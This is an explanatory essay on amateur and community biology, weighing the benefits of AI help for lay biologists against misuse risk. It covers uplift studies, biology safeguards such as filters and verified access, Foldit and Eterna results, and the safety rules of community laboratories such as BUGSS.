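# Weighing the benefits of AI help for amateur biologists against the risk of misuse

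## Amateur biology, dual-use knowledge and AI assistance

Amateur biologists work outside universities, companies and government laboratories. They work in kitchens, garages and shared laboratories open to the public, or at a computer with someone else's data. AI systems now give them help that used to come mostly from colleagues and teachers, such as explaining papers, suggesting experiments and offering possible reasons why an experiment failed. Someone who means harm can ask for the same help, so some AI companies restrict what their systems will answer about biology.

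*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) uses the question "What features of viral surface proteins are recognized by human antibodies?" to show how little the wording of a request can reveal about whether answering it would do harm. That depends on who is asking and why. The same question could come from a member of a community laboratory preparing an evening class on vaccines or from someone who wants to hurt people. An AI system that sees only the text can't tell them apart, and asking for a reason does not help much because the system can't check the reply. It will therefore either answer both and help the person who wants to do harm, which Wybitul calls an under-refusal, or refuse both and fail the teacher, which he calls an over-refusal.

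### Who the amateurs are

An amateur, or lay, biologist is a person who does biology outside a university, company or government laboratory, whatever their education. Many have advanced degrees. *Seven Myths and Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet, 2013) reports a survey for the Woodrow Wilson Center that received 359 replies. Of the respondents, 19% had a doctoral-level degree (including law and medicine), 27% had a master's and 37% had completed college. More than a quarter also worked in an academic, corporate or government laboratory. In a 2021 survey cited in *Make your own laboratory* (Eireiner, 2025), 76% held a degree in the natural sciences or were studying for one. Eireiner warns that people who work alone at home may be underrepresented in the study's interviews, and surveys of an organised movement presumably miss them too.

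Hobbyists work at home or in a hackerspace, a shared workshop where most people work on electronics. Members of a community laboratory share a space that is open to the public and usually run by a non-profit, which funds it through fees, donations and paid classes. Student teams are a borderline case. The best known enter the International Genetically Engineered Machine (iGEM) competition, in which students design and build biological systems in living cells, typically with guidance from senior faculty.

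Volunteers in citizen science collect data, analyse it or solve part of a research problem, and many of them never need a laboratory. Patients, relatives and pet owners who set out to learn everything about one disease may also run no experiments. They want to understand a paper, a test result or a treatment, and a chatbot can provide all of that help.

The labels for amateur biology overlap, and people disagree over them. *Navigating biosafety concerns within COVID-19 do-it-yourself (DIY) science* (Wexler, Choi and colleagues, 2023) lists "biohacking", "community biology", "participant-led research" and "biomedical citizen science" among the names in use for research outside institutions.

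### From a pub in Cambridge to community laboratories

People without scientific posts studied living things long before amateurs began working with DNA. *Reintegrating Amateurs into Biology Research*, by De Lange, dates the first distinctions between amateur and professional biologists to the 19th century, and the rise of the biologist as a laboratory professional to the 20th. According to Grushkin and colleagues, the idea of amateur work with DNA took shape around 2000, when the Human Genome Project completed a working draft and journalists predicted amateur genomicists on the model of amateur astronomers. Do-it-yourself biology, or DIYbio, got its name and its first organisation in 2008. On May 24 of that year, about 25 people met in the back room of a pub in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Mac Cowell, who founded DIYbio.org with Jason Bobe, asked them whether DIYbio could become "the Homebrew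 Computer Club of biology". Many of those present were academics; the organisation's own history, *About DIYbio.org*, lists a dozen graduate students and a few Harvard and MIT professors, along with several software engineers and one teenager.

After the 2008 recession, hobbyists could afford the used equipment that shrinking biotech companies sold on eBay, and the cost of reading and writing DNA also fell within their reach. In April 2009 iGEM barred amateur teams, citing safety liability, and the amateurs began to organise their own safety work. Kuiken's *The Global "DIYbio" Community* (2020) dates the first American community laboratories to December 2010. By 2013 Grushkin and colleagues had counted at least 14 in Europe and North America, and a 2016 paper, *DIY-Bio*, gives 72 local groups worldwide, based on DIYbio.org's list. Growth has been more uneven since. Eireiner found that British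 groups lost members after the pandemic began while German ones kept going online, and that Montreal's community laboratory closed its physical space indefinitely in 2022.

### Dual-use and uplift

Knowledge is dual-use when people can use it for benefit or harm. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, give a narrower definition common in security policy, in which the same research can serve peaceful purposes or warfare and terrorism. Beneficial and harmful projects can even involve the same work. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives the example of live vaccines in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which explains the company's restrictions. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it is meant to protect against.

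Taken literally, though, the label "dual-use" covers most of biology, since anyone who has learned to grow yeast has learned something about growing microbes. The label is of little use until someone specifies how much a given answer would help and whom it would help.

Uplift is how much better people do with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. If a share *p*₁ of people complete a task with AI and a share *p*₀ complete it without AI, the uplift is *p*₁ − *p*₀. A chatbot that reproduces a textbook page for someone who owns the textbook provides almost no uplift, even if the page looks alarming in a transcript.

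The second term does as much to the result as the first. In a ten-person pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, saw three of five beginners with AI finish a harmless task at the first attempt against one of five with the internet alone, but after a second attempt the score was four against three. The same ten people yield an uplift of 40 percentage points or of 20, depending on how many tries they get. (With groups this small, either figure could be chance.)

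Researchers and companies also use "uplift" to mean different things, so the claim that a model "provides uplift" is ambiguous without a definition. Romero-Severson and colleagues use "real uplift" only for cases in which AI enables an untrained person to perform a complex task competently, so an improvement short of competence does not count. Anthropic, writing about malicious actors, uses "significant uplift" to mean capabilities that those actors could not find anywhere else. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, define capability uplift by what AI systems can do quickly and with little human expertise, without comparing it to what people could do without AI.

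Uplift also depends on who is being helped. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask sharper questions and judge the answers, while experts in the field mostly gain speed and breadth. According to the trade magazine R&D World, Anthropic is concerned that its Fable 5.1 model could lower barriers to weapons for someone with a basic technical background. Many amateur biologists have that background, so a restriction aimed at that level of training will affect them, even though their training implies nothing about their intentions.

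The lay benefit of AI is likewise the gain in learning, safe practice or useful results that it gives amateurs with legitimate aims, beyond what they would have managed anyway. Many of them have poor alternatives. Eireiner's interviewees in Canada, Britain and Germany described overburdened organisers and too little training for newcomers. Someone working alone at home may have nobody to ask, whereas a professional who loses access to a chatbot still has colleagues. So there is some reason to expect the largest uplift among people with the fewest other resources, whether their intentions are good or bad.

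### Knowledge and skill

An AI system can pass on knowledge that people can put into words. Laboratory work also takes tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and struggle to write down. Jefferson and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi's line that "we can know more than we can tell", and they distinguish three forms of tacit knowledge. "Weak" tacit knowledge could be written down, but nobody has done it. "Somatic" knowledge is physical skill learned through practice. "Collective" knowledge is shared among specialists who work together, none of whom has all of it.

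Only the first of these looks easy to convey through a chat window. *Beyond the Desk* (2026), a study of AI help with physical tasks in science, describes researchers who judge problems on the spot by sight, touch and even smell. The Los Alamos team ran into this difficulty while designing its pilot. Volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that took video and audio, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on machines that had none. The problem seemed to go away with a later model, used in text form.

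Experts disagree about how much of a barrier a lack of laboratory skill is. For years, this barrier was a main reason not to worry about amateurs with written instructions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, argues that even error-free instructions do not confer laboratory skill, and that a beginner cannot tell a sound AI answer from a faulty one. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reply that the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons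 Risk*, go further and argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security.

Both camps cite iGEM. Jia and colleagues treat the 7,500 students who compete each year as evidence that ordinary people pick up laboratory skills quickly. Jefferson and colleagues point to failed experiments, heavy faculty guidance and one student who gave up lab work after a few weeks because the project left no time to learn the basics. These observations are compatible, because people with a teacher close by gain basic competence fairly quickly, and iGEM provides little evidence about people without one. The important question for an amateur at home is whether an AI system can stand in for the teacher, and answering it requires trials.

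The answer is also changing as AI models improve. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed transcripts from a 2025 trial and found that the models of the time often gave wrong advice, so lack of skill only partly explained the beginners' difficulties. Models from 2026 did better. Automation could also reduce the need for skill. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a plain-language request into a molecular biology experiment, although people still built the lab, prepared its supplies and stepped in when equipment failed.

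### Biosafety and biosecurity

Biosafety means preventing accidental exposure, release or other harm from legitimate work. Biosecurity means preventing misuse, which covers the deliberate or unauthorised making, acquiring or releasing of something dangerous. Chan and colleagues distinguish the two in roughly these terms. In the opening example, the community laboratory member raises a biosafety question if they get careless, while the other person is a biosecurity problem however careful they are.

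Safety measures such as good ventilation do not stop someone who intends harm, and a filter meant to stop misuse can hinder safe practice, because a beginner who asks whether something is too risky to handle at home has to name it. Most amateur work is much less risky than that. Nearly all the people in the 2013 survey kept to Biosafety Level 1, the lowest standard level, which covers organisms that do not cause disease. Community laboratories hold members to such limits through rules and supervision, and AI plays little part in this.

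### What AI systems can do and what companies withhold

AI systems have outperformed many human experts on written and computational biology tests for some time. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 large language models, released between November 2022 and April 2025, on eight sets of biology questions. Over that period, the top score on a hard test of virology troubleshooting more than quadrupled, and the best model did twice as well as the virologists. By August 2026, Anthropic was stating that Fable 5, its most capable generally available model at the time, could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. The evidence that AI helps with physical work is weaker. Chan and colleagues conclude from the trials so far that AI does improve people's performance, but mainly on tasks done on a computer.

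Companies have responded by restricting access. A filter, or classifier, is a smaller automated system that detects requests or answers in a restricted area and blocks or reroutes them. Anthropic sends filtered requests to a less capable model, a step known as a fallback. False positives, which are harmless requests caught by the filter, were common at first because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and loosened the filter only later. How much a false positive hurts the user again depends on the counterfactual, which here is the answer the more capable model would have given. The difference between the two models' answers may be trivial for a question about cell division and serious for a hard one.

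Some companies pair filters with verified access, a programme that gives vetted users fewer restrictions than the general public. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, and organisations in biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A non-profit community laboratory might conceivably qualify, but a pet owner with a sick dog would not, because they are not an organisation. None of these controls applies to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. As open-weight models improve, they change what both honest and dishonest users could do without the companies' restricted models.

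Verification rules can burden some honest users much more than others. Wybitul estimates that if a company required verification for every question about pathogens, a deliberately crude rule, only 0.85% of queries would be affected, and calls the effect on usefulness minimal. That may well be right as an average over all users, but averages are a poor guide to fairness here. Someone taking a microbiology course at a community laboratory might find that most of their questions require verification. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) argues more generally that anyone who evaluates a safeguard should measure both the useful performance it preserves and the legitimate access it restricts.

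Both the benefits to amateurs and the risk of misuse are hard to measure. Researchers have to estimate how much AI would help a person with bad intentions by testing stand-ins on harmless tasks, and the benefits to amateurs are spread across classes, hobby projects and private worries about a diagnosis. A company still has to decide what its AI will give a teacher and a person with bad intentions when they type the same sentence. To restrict that help fairly, it must know something about both people and what each could do without it.

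## What amateurs have contributed to biology

Most amateur contributions to biology predate chatbots, so they give some idea of what amateurs can do without AI. The best-documented results come from two online games, Foldit and Eterna, in which players work on research problems and professional laboratories test their answers. Amateurs have also recorded wild species, built cheap equipment, taught beginners and looked for treatments for sick relatives and pets. The evidence for these other contributions is uneven. Researchers have measured the use of species records fairly well but have barely measured the effects of teaching.

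### Foldit

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington used to search for these shapes with a screensaver that ran on volunteers' computers. In the interview *Protein designer David Baker* (2020), Baker recalls that volunteers watching the screensaver wrote in to say they could fold the protein better themselves. Their letters led to Foldit, a game in which players pull and twist a three-dimensional model of a protein. The game scores them on the model's estimated energy, because proteins tend to settle into their lowest-energy shape.

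The game's best-known success concerns an enzyme from a monkey virus. *Crystal structure of a monomeric retroviral protease solved by protein folding game* (Khatib, DiMaio and colleagues, 2011) explains that researchers had crystals of the enzyme but had failed for more than a decade to work out its structure. Researchers often need a roughly correct model of a protein to interpret the pattern that X-rays produce when they pass through its crystal. All the models of this enzyme were too inaccurate. An automated method that had succeeded in more than half of comparable cases also failed.

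The scientists gave Foldit players three weeks to improve ten rough models. The player spvincent quickly made a better model, his or her teammate grabhorn improved the core of the protein, and then mimi moved a misplaced loop into position. Mimi's model was good enough for the scientists to interpret the X-ray pattern. Within hours, standard software showed that the solution was almost certainly correct. This was a strong check because the game had not used the X-ray data in its scoring. The scientists completed the structure a few days later.

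Khatib and colleagues state that most Foldit players have little or no background in biochemistry. Professionals did all the laboratory work, including purifying the protein, growing the crystals and collecting the X-ray data. They also built the game and chose this enzyme partly because it was small enough for players to handle.

The same paper reports that players did worse in an international contest in protein structure prediction. On proteins with known relatives, they fell short of the best automated methods. On proteins without known relatives, they mostly made tiny changes to starting models that were already wrong. The exception was a team that picked out the best of five computer-generated models, which the software had ranked fourth, and improved it into the best entry from any group.

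Designing a new protein is more open-ended than finding the shape of an existing one. In *De novo protein design by citizen scientists*, Koepnick, Flatten and colleagues (2019) gave players a straight chain and seven days to fold it into a stable shape and choose the amino acids that would hold it there. At first the top-scoring designs were useless, stretched-out structures without a core, which scored well because their calculated energy was low. The scientists added three rules to exclude them, and players moved on to compact designs. The team made 12 of these in the laboratory, and 6 folded.

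When the scientists asked for more varied shapes, only 4 of 37 designs worked. The players had exposed a flaw in Rosetta, the professional software used for the game's scoring. It underestimated the strain in certain bends of the protein chain. Professionals had missed the flaw because they usually built models from fragments of natural proteins, where such strain is rare. After the team corrected the software and gave players better tools, 46 of 97 designs worked.

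In total, 56 of the 146 designs the team tested were successful. They came from 36 players, and one had a fold nobody had seen in nature. The team determined the detailed structures of four and found them nearly identical to the players' models. The 38% success rate excludes designs the team discarded before testing because its software predicted they would fold differently. The professionals who repaired the game also contributed a great deal to the improvement from 4 in 37 to almost half. Still, the players' odd designs led to a correction that is now standard in Rosetta and may have been more valuable than any single protein they designed.

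Later results are more modest. *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* (2016) describes a contest to fit one protein to experimental data, in which a team of Foldit players beat trained crystallographers, undergraduates and automatic software. *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers* (Petrides, Joosten and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar effort on 58 published structures of poor quality. Starting from the players' versions improved an overall quality score in 43 cases. That score reflects whether the atoms sit in physically plausible positions, which the game also rewards. The fit to the experimental data showed no clear trend, with four structures becoming significantly better and four significantly worse. Some of the winning solutions came entirely from scripts and automated tools, so part of this work may soon not need human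 players.

Foldit players have also tried drug design. In the project that *Drugit* (2025) describes, they suggested several thousand molecules over ten rounds, and an expert panel helped choose which to make. One of these molecules bound to its target the way its player had intended. The paper presents this as a proof of concept, which seems right for one confirmed molecule out of thousands.

### Eterna

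Eterna players design molecules of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that can fold into useful shapes. Laboratories make and test the designs in large numbers and send back the measurements, so players can revise their ideas after each round. Four players were lead authors of a paper about what makes an RNA structure hard to design. According to Stanford Medicine (2016), players discovered that more symmetrical structures are harder to design, and algorithms independently confirmed it. One of the four, Michelle Wu, was also a PhD student in biomedical informatics at Stanford, so not every player is strictly an amateur.

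The most ambitious Eterna project, OpenTB, concerned tuberculosis. Researchers had found that the activity of three genes in a patient's blood could help distinguish active tuberculosis from latent infection and other diseases. If *A*, *B* and *C* are the concentrations of RNA from these genes, the score is *AB*/*C*², and a value above 1/16 points to active disease. Measuring this score normally takes expensive equipment. *Compact RNA sensors for increasingly complex functions of multiple inputs* (Choe, Andreasson et al., 2025) asked players to design a single RNA molecule that would do the calculation and signal the result.

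Players worked up to this through easier puzzles, including one in which they designed sensors that compute simple logical functions of two inputs. The best performance measure in that puzzle rose from about 20 in the first round to more than 100 in the second. Players also changed the experiment for the second round of OpenTB by selecting new fragments of the three genes for the sensor to recognise and asking for a longer signalling molecule. These changes seem to have mattered, because performance fell back to its first-round level when the scientists returned to the original sequences in a third round.

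The scientists tested one of the best sensors on 144 mixtures with known concentrations. It correctly identified 89.5% of the positive mixtures and 89.6% of the negative ones. That is impressive for one small molecule, but the mixtures were artificial and contained short pieces of RNA, not patients' blood. OpenTB produced a promising sensor, but turning it into a diagnostic test would still take a great deal of work.

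*Crowdsourced RNA design discovers diverse, reversible, efficient, self-contained molecular switches* (2022) reports that the best player designs beat an algorithm called Ribologic in all eight puzzles of one test, but notes as a limitation that the test included no other algorithm. Choe and colleagues then built an algorithm based on the players' strategies. Its best tuberculosis sensor performed about as well as the players', although it took longer to find.

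Eterna players have also supplied training data for machine learning. During the pandemic, scientists needed to predict how quickly the RNA in vaccines would break down. *Deep learning models for predicting RNA degradation via dual crowdsourcing* (2022) describes a public contest in which entrants trained models on measurements of 6,043 pieces of RNA collected through Eterna. The winning model's predictions fell within experimental error of the measurements for 41% of the positions along the RNA. The whole experiment took less than six months.

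### Recording wild species

Many more people contribute to biology by reporting what they see outdoors. iNaturalist, one of the largest projects of this kind, began in 2008 as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley. Users upload a photograph or sound recording with a date and location, and other users help identify the species. Once enough of them agree, the site marks the observation as "research grade" and can share it with the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, an international database that scientists use to study where species live.

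*iNaturalist accelerates biodiversity research* (Mason et al., 2025) found that the number of peer-reviewed studies using iNaturalist data had grown tenfold in five years, and that the studies covered 128 countries. An observation is not valuable just because it appears in a study, and volunteers record more where people live and more of the species that people notice. But professionals could not plausibly have taken all the photographs that volunteers contributed, and the volunteers needed no laboratory and very little specialist knowledge.

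### Cheap equipment and open projects

Amateurs who know electronics have made laboratory equipment more affordable. Grushkin and colleagues give the example of OpenPCR, a kit for building a machine that copies DNA. It cost $600 when a professional machine cost more than $2,000, and its plans were free online. About 40% of the people in their survey had built some of their own equipment. The company Opentrons, which makes relatively cheap robots for handling liquids, began at the Brooklyn community laboratory Genspace. Professionals benefit too. University scientists in Santa Barbara used equipment from the amateur movement to develop a potential COVID-19 test, according to *Empowering Do-it-yourself Biology by Doing-it-together*, a submission by Zulkefli, Tan and colleagues to a British government consultation.

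Projects that aimed at a biological product have done less well. The Open Insulin Project started in 2015 at Counter Culture Labs, a community laboratory in Oakland, California, and raised about $16,000 from the public. Insulin was expensive in the United States, and the volunteers wanted to develop a way to make it that anyone could use without paying to license a patent. Nine years later, the project was still working towards an insulin that patients could use. Getting microbes to produce the protein is an early step. An injected medicine also has to be pure and consistent from batch to batch, and somebody has to pay for a factory, safety tests and regulatory approval.

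OpenCovid19 developed in a similar way, but much faster. Just One Giant Lab, an online science coalition, started the programme in March 2020 to develop cheap, open responses to the pandemic. Volunteers worked on tests, contact-tracing software, face masks and ventilators, and the coalition reported record levels of participation. It also said it wanted professional laboratories to evaluate its tests before they were widely used. This was responsible, because community laboratories should not handle patients' samples. Zulkefli and colleagues describe the programme's aims and the enthusiasm for it at length, but they do not name any of its tests that passed such an evaluation.

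Workshops around the world reportedly adapted openly shared designs for protective and medical equipment and made the equipment for local hospitals. This seems to have been the quickest practical benefit of the volunteer response, and it needed very little biology.

The early attention an amateur project receives is a poor guide to its results. As an example of a new way to pay for research, Grushkin and colleagues cite a group of Californian amateurs who raised almost $500,000 in 30 days to make a glowing plant. In 2017 the founder told backers that the money had run out, and the backers never received their plants.

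### Teaching and recruitment

Participants in the 2013 survey most often described their projects as educational, and most were still learning the basics, according to Grushkin and colleagues. In the previous two years, about 45% had added a gene to bacteria and 13% had synthesised a gene. That seems a respectable record for evening classes, though it looks weak to someone who expects discoveries.

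It is unclear how much people learn from this work. Zulkefli and colleagues mention a Rockefeller University programme in which high school students and professional scientists used DNA to identify the fish in sushi. They argue that such programmes help produce the next generation of scientists. They may well be right, but they give examples rather than measurements, and students who sign up may have been heading for scientific careers anyway. To measure the effect on recruitment, researchers would also have to follow similar students who did not take part.

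### A dog, a chatbot and a cancer vaccine

The best-known case of a lay person using AI in biological research is that of Paul Conyngham, a technology entrepreneur in Sydney. His rescue dog, Rosie, had mast cell cancer, a common skin cancer in dogs. Surgery and chemotherapy had not stopped it, and vets gave her months to live. According to Fortune (2026), ChatGPT suggested immunotherapy, which uses the immune system against cancer, and directed Conyngham to a genomics centre at the University of New South Wales. He paid the university to sequence DNA from Rosie's tumour.

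Conyngham first looked for an existing drug. He used AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, to model a protein involved in the cancer, and found a drug that might act on it. According to the health magazine POZ, the manufacturer would not supply the drug for a dog. He then turned to a vaccine made specifically for Rosie's tumour. It would use mRNA, a form of RNA that carries instructions for making proteins, to train the immune system to recognise the cancer.

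Accounts differ on who analysed the tumour data and which AI tools Conyngham used. In *ChatGPT and AlphaFold Help Design Personalized Vaccine for Dog with Cancer* (The Scientist, 2026), Roberts quotes the university chemist Pall Thordarson, who says that Conyngham used AI to find the vaccine's targets in the tumour data. Bioplatforms Australia's *AI and genomics combine to create personalised cancer vaccine for dog* (2026) states that the university's genomics centre did both the sequencing and the mutation analysis. Both could be right if the centre identified the mutations and Conyngham chose among them. Roberts mentions ChatGPT and AlphaFold, while POZ reports that Conyngham used Grok, xAI's chatbot, for the final design.

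It is easier to say who did the physical work. University scientists sequenced the tumour, and Thordarson's team made the vaccine. Conyngham prepared the long application for ethical approval, and a vet at the University of Queensland treated the dog. Conyngham had no background in biology, but he was not a typical beginner. He was an engineer with experience in machine learning, and he had told a sceptical scientist at the genomics centre that he could handle the data.

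Within a month, Rosie had gone from limited mobility to jumping a fence to chase a rabbit, according to Conyngham. Fortune wrote that most of her tumours had shrunk, while Conyngham said "several" in his August announcement, which PYMNTS's *One Dog's Cancer Vaccine Just Became a Real Company* (2026) quotes. The vaccine did not cure her, and tumours remained. She received it together with another cancer drug, which removes a brake on the immune system, and Thordarson told Roberts that it was difficult to separate their effects.

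Even if the vaccine helped, the part that Conyngham and the AI designed might not have been the reason. Steven Lin, a cancer physician who was not involved, pointed out to Roberts that mRNA without a personalised target can also make tumours more responsive to the type of drug Rosie received, and he called for a larger study. Conyngham has since founded a company, Gamgee, which was running clinical trials in Australia by August 2026. Those trials could show whether the approach works if they compare treated dogs with similar untreated ones, but they would reveal less about its use in people. Melissa Fullwood, a university biologist in Singapore, explains in NTU Singapore's *AI Helped Find a Life-Saving Medicine for a Beloved Dog* (2026) that vets have more freedom to try experimental treatments, whereas new human treatments must go through rigorous clinical trials.

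Conyngham's case is weak evidence that a layman and a chatbot can design a cancer treatment, but better evidence that AI can help a determined outsider find the right scientists and take part in their work. No one knows how far he would have got with a search engine and several months of reading.

### Have supporters overstated the benefits?

Professional biologists have not always taken amateurs seriously. Grushkin and colleagues recall a 2009 quote in Nature Biotechnology about what amateurs might contribute: "This is a joke, right?" The Foldit and Eterna results are good evidence against that view, but supporters have exaggerated some of the successes.

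Foldit players predicted the shape of an enzyme from a monkey virus. Grushkin and colleagues call it an "HIV enzyme", but Khatib and colleagues suggested only that its structure could help in the design of HIV drugs. Zulkefli and colleagues write that OpenTB used Eterna data to develop tuberculosis detection devices, although the sensors that Choe and colleagues describe in 2025 had been tried only on artificial mixtures. Zulkefli and colleagues' list of benefits from amateur biology also includes a rapid COVID-19 test that an Australian community laboratory based on a design by scientists at the University of Pennsylvania.

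A more serious problem is selection bias. The Foldit and Eterna papers report how many designs failed, so readers can weigh the successes against the failures. Nobody has a comparable count of what community laboratories and home biologists attempted, and the same few names (OpenPCR, Opentrons, Open Insulin) keep coming up. Counting published papers, however, would understate what amateurs have done because, as Grushkin and colleagues note, many have no interest in journals and would be just as happy to put their results on a blog.

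Amateurs also depend heavily on professionals, who tested every laboratory result from Foldit and Eterna and made Rosie's vaccine. But how much the amateurs added is better judged by what the professionals would have achieved without them. Professionals had tried and failed for more than ten years to solve the structure of the monkey virus enzyme. Thordarson's laboratory had never worked on a cancer vaccine before Conyngham asked for one, so Conyngham's main contribution may have been to bring the scientists a problem they would not otherwise have worked on.

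Little of the proven benefit required knowledge that anyone would want to restrict. Foldit players manipulated shapes, iNaturalist users photographed beetles and flowers, and the builders of OpenPCR mostly needed to know electronics. If an AI company refused every advanced biology question, these projects would lose very little. A project's topic can be a poor guide to the knowledge it requires. Foldit players worked on an enzyme from a monkey virus without needing to know how to handle a virus.

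Open Insulin, the COVID-19 tests and Rosie's vaccine needed much more biology, and questions about such work could come closer to the subjects that AI companies restrict. These projects also have the fewest finished results. Restrictions could still hold amateurs back, because some of these projects may have achieved little for lack of expert help, and AI could now provide some of it.

### Where AI could help amateurs do more

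AI will probably add least to the puzzle-solving that made Foldit and Eterna famous. Software already does some of that work without players, and an amateur who gives a puzzle to an AI system contributes mainly the decision to run it. The players' strange solutions may remain useful for longer, because they expose flaws in software that professionals use in more predictable ways.

AI should benefit species recording modestly. iNaturalist already uses image recognition to suggest names for what people photograph, and better suggestions would save its volunteer identifiers time, but people would still have to go outside and find the organisms. AI could do more for amateurs who want to analyse the records, since many of them know their local wildlife well but have never learned statistics or programming.

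The gains could be larger for people who build equipment or teach themselves. A chatbot can help write control software, find a mistake in a design and explain a concept as often as needed to someone who has no teacher. Patients and pet owners may gain the most. Conyngham's case suggests that AI can help them work with data and approach the right specialist with a sensible request.

AI's advice could also help volunteers with more ambitious biological projects, if they have the laboratory skill to act on it. Even with it, Open Insulin's volunteers would still have had to find a manufacturer, pay for the safety tests and persuade a regulator.

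## How community laboratories manage safety

A community laboratory may have a retired biochemist working beside a complete beginner, with a few volunteers looking after both. It manages risk mainly by controlling who works there and what they bring in. The Baltimore Under Ground Science Space (BUGSS) is a good example because it publishes its rules in detail. In the *BUGSS Safety Manual*, Burkett and Wonilowicz (2025) write that the laboratory should operate safely "without requiring everyone to become safety experts".

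### From induction to a first project

BUGSS admits people to its laboratory area only if they have completed its safety orientation, are taking a class with an instructor, or are guests of a trained member. Guests may watch, but they may not do any laboratory work until they have completed the orientation.

Some laboratories also test what newcomers have learned. Makespace, in Cambridge, England, requires them to score 100% on a safety quiz and then complete a practical assessment with a volunteer trainer. At BioCurious, a community laboratory in California, everyone who wants to do laboratory work must take the orientation, whatever their education, according to Jefferson and colleagues. At SoundBio, in Washington State, members take safety training after the laboratory approves their project proposal, and staff must then certify that they can use the relevant materials before the project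 begins.

Laboratories differ in how closely they review projects. BioCurious requires members to register every project with its safety board for review before they start. Its rules seem to have tightened since 2014, when Jefferson and colleagues described a committee that reviewed requests to use organisms outside an approved list. Kuiken reports in *DIYbio* that Genspace recruited an advisory board from universities, government and industry in December 2011. The board answers safety questions, reviews certain projects and checks that members follow the National Institutes of Health guidelines on recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different sources. Applicants to Genspace today also meet the laboratory manager.

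BUGSS gives its members general policies and explains the reasons for them, rather than review every experiment. It expects members to make responsible decisions "with basic oversight". If the policies do not expressly permit something, the member has to write to the safety officer before obtaining any samples.

Under these policies, the newcomer may look at the garden soil under a microscope or extract DNA from it, as long as they have no reason to think it contains anything harmful. To grow microbes from it, they need the safety officer's permission and an agreed written procedure. Burkett and Wonilowicz explain that microbes that cause no disease in the quantities found in nature can become dangerous when cultured. These rules let the newcomer do much of the project without waiting for a committee, but members have to recognise when a plan falls outside the rules, which beginners find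 hard. BioCurious's system relies less on members' judgement but takes more of the reviewers' time.

### Limits, supervision and waste

BUGSS normally works at Biosafety Level 1, but it will consider requests for Level 2 work in restricted areas. BioCurious does not go above Level 1. BUGSS lets members recombine DNA, but they may not try to create an organism that could cause disease in people, use DNA from pathogens on a federal control list, or genetically engineer an animal. Members may analyse their own saliva but not anyone else's, and they may not work with blood.

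The laboratory also keeps an inventory of organisms and chemicals. Anyone who wants to bring in something new needs written approval from the safety officer, and staff record what enters and leaves. A member who brings in a microbe has to document what it is and where it came from. Burkett and Wonilowicz concede that the procedures are "somewhat burdensome" and hope that requests will become rare as the inventory grows.

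Grushkin and colleagues think controls like these also make a community laboratory a poor place to prepare an attack. An attacker would have to get past the people who approve members and materials, then work beside others who might notice. The laboratory would also lack the equipment to protect the attacker from a dangerous pathogen, though this would deter only someone who understood the danger and cared about it. Grushkin and colleagues accept that a determined person might overcome these obstacles, or learn skills in the laboratory and misuse them elsewhere.

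Supervision is looser than the entry rules suggest. BUGSS advises members against working alone, especially with hazardous materials, but does not forbid it. BioCurious is stricter with children, who must have an adult with them at all times, and both child and adult must pass the safety test. Checking that members follow the rules takes staff or volunteers, and even a laboratory with excellent rules may have nobody free to do it. The organisers in Eireiner's study were overburdened and often had day jobs as well.

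Even an American community laboratory that sets its own scientific limits must follow some outside rules, including laws on waste. Maryland regulates the disposal of any living cells that a laboratory has grown or experimented on, and of anything that has touched them. BUGSS tells members to plan disposal before they begin, and it wants to discuss any chemical that needs a specialist contractor before the chemical arrives. It must also meet federal transport rules and its insurer's requirements.

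Laboratories publish much less about what happens to members who break the rules. London Biohackspace's *BioLab Rules* require everyone with safety training to report breaches to the biosafety officer, and end with a warning to anyone caught breaking the rules. The BUGSS manual contains no procedure for expelling a member. The laboratory could presumably just stop letting the person in, but that would protect only the laboratory, because the person would keep their skills and could carry on at home.

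### Training from professionals

In August 2019, BUGSS hosted a three-day biosafety course for community laboratories and biohackers from around the world. Grushkin and Kuiken had obtained the funding, and professional biosafety officers from ABSA International taught the course. According to BUGSS's *Checking Ourselves Before Wrecking Ourselves*, the officers encouraged participants to find solutions that suited their own spaces instead of copying other people's. This seems wise, since a university's safety procedures may assume equipment and staff that a community laboratory doesn't have. BUGSS gives no evidence on whether accidents or risky habits became less common afterwards.

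In January 2013, DIYbio.org and the Wilson Center launched Ask a Biosafety Expert, a free service that let amateurs put questions to professionals. It "ran for several years", according to DIYbio.org's *Safety* page, but has since closed. Genspace's *Community Biology Biosafety Handbook Portal* offers an open manual for community laboratories, which is still labelled a beta draft. An amateur with an urgent question might now be more likely to ask a chatbot.

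### What the 2013 survey found

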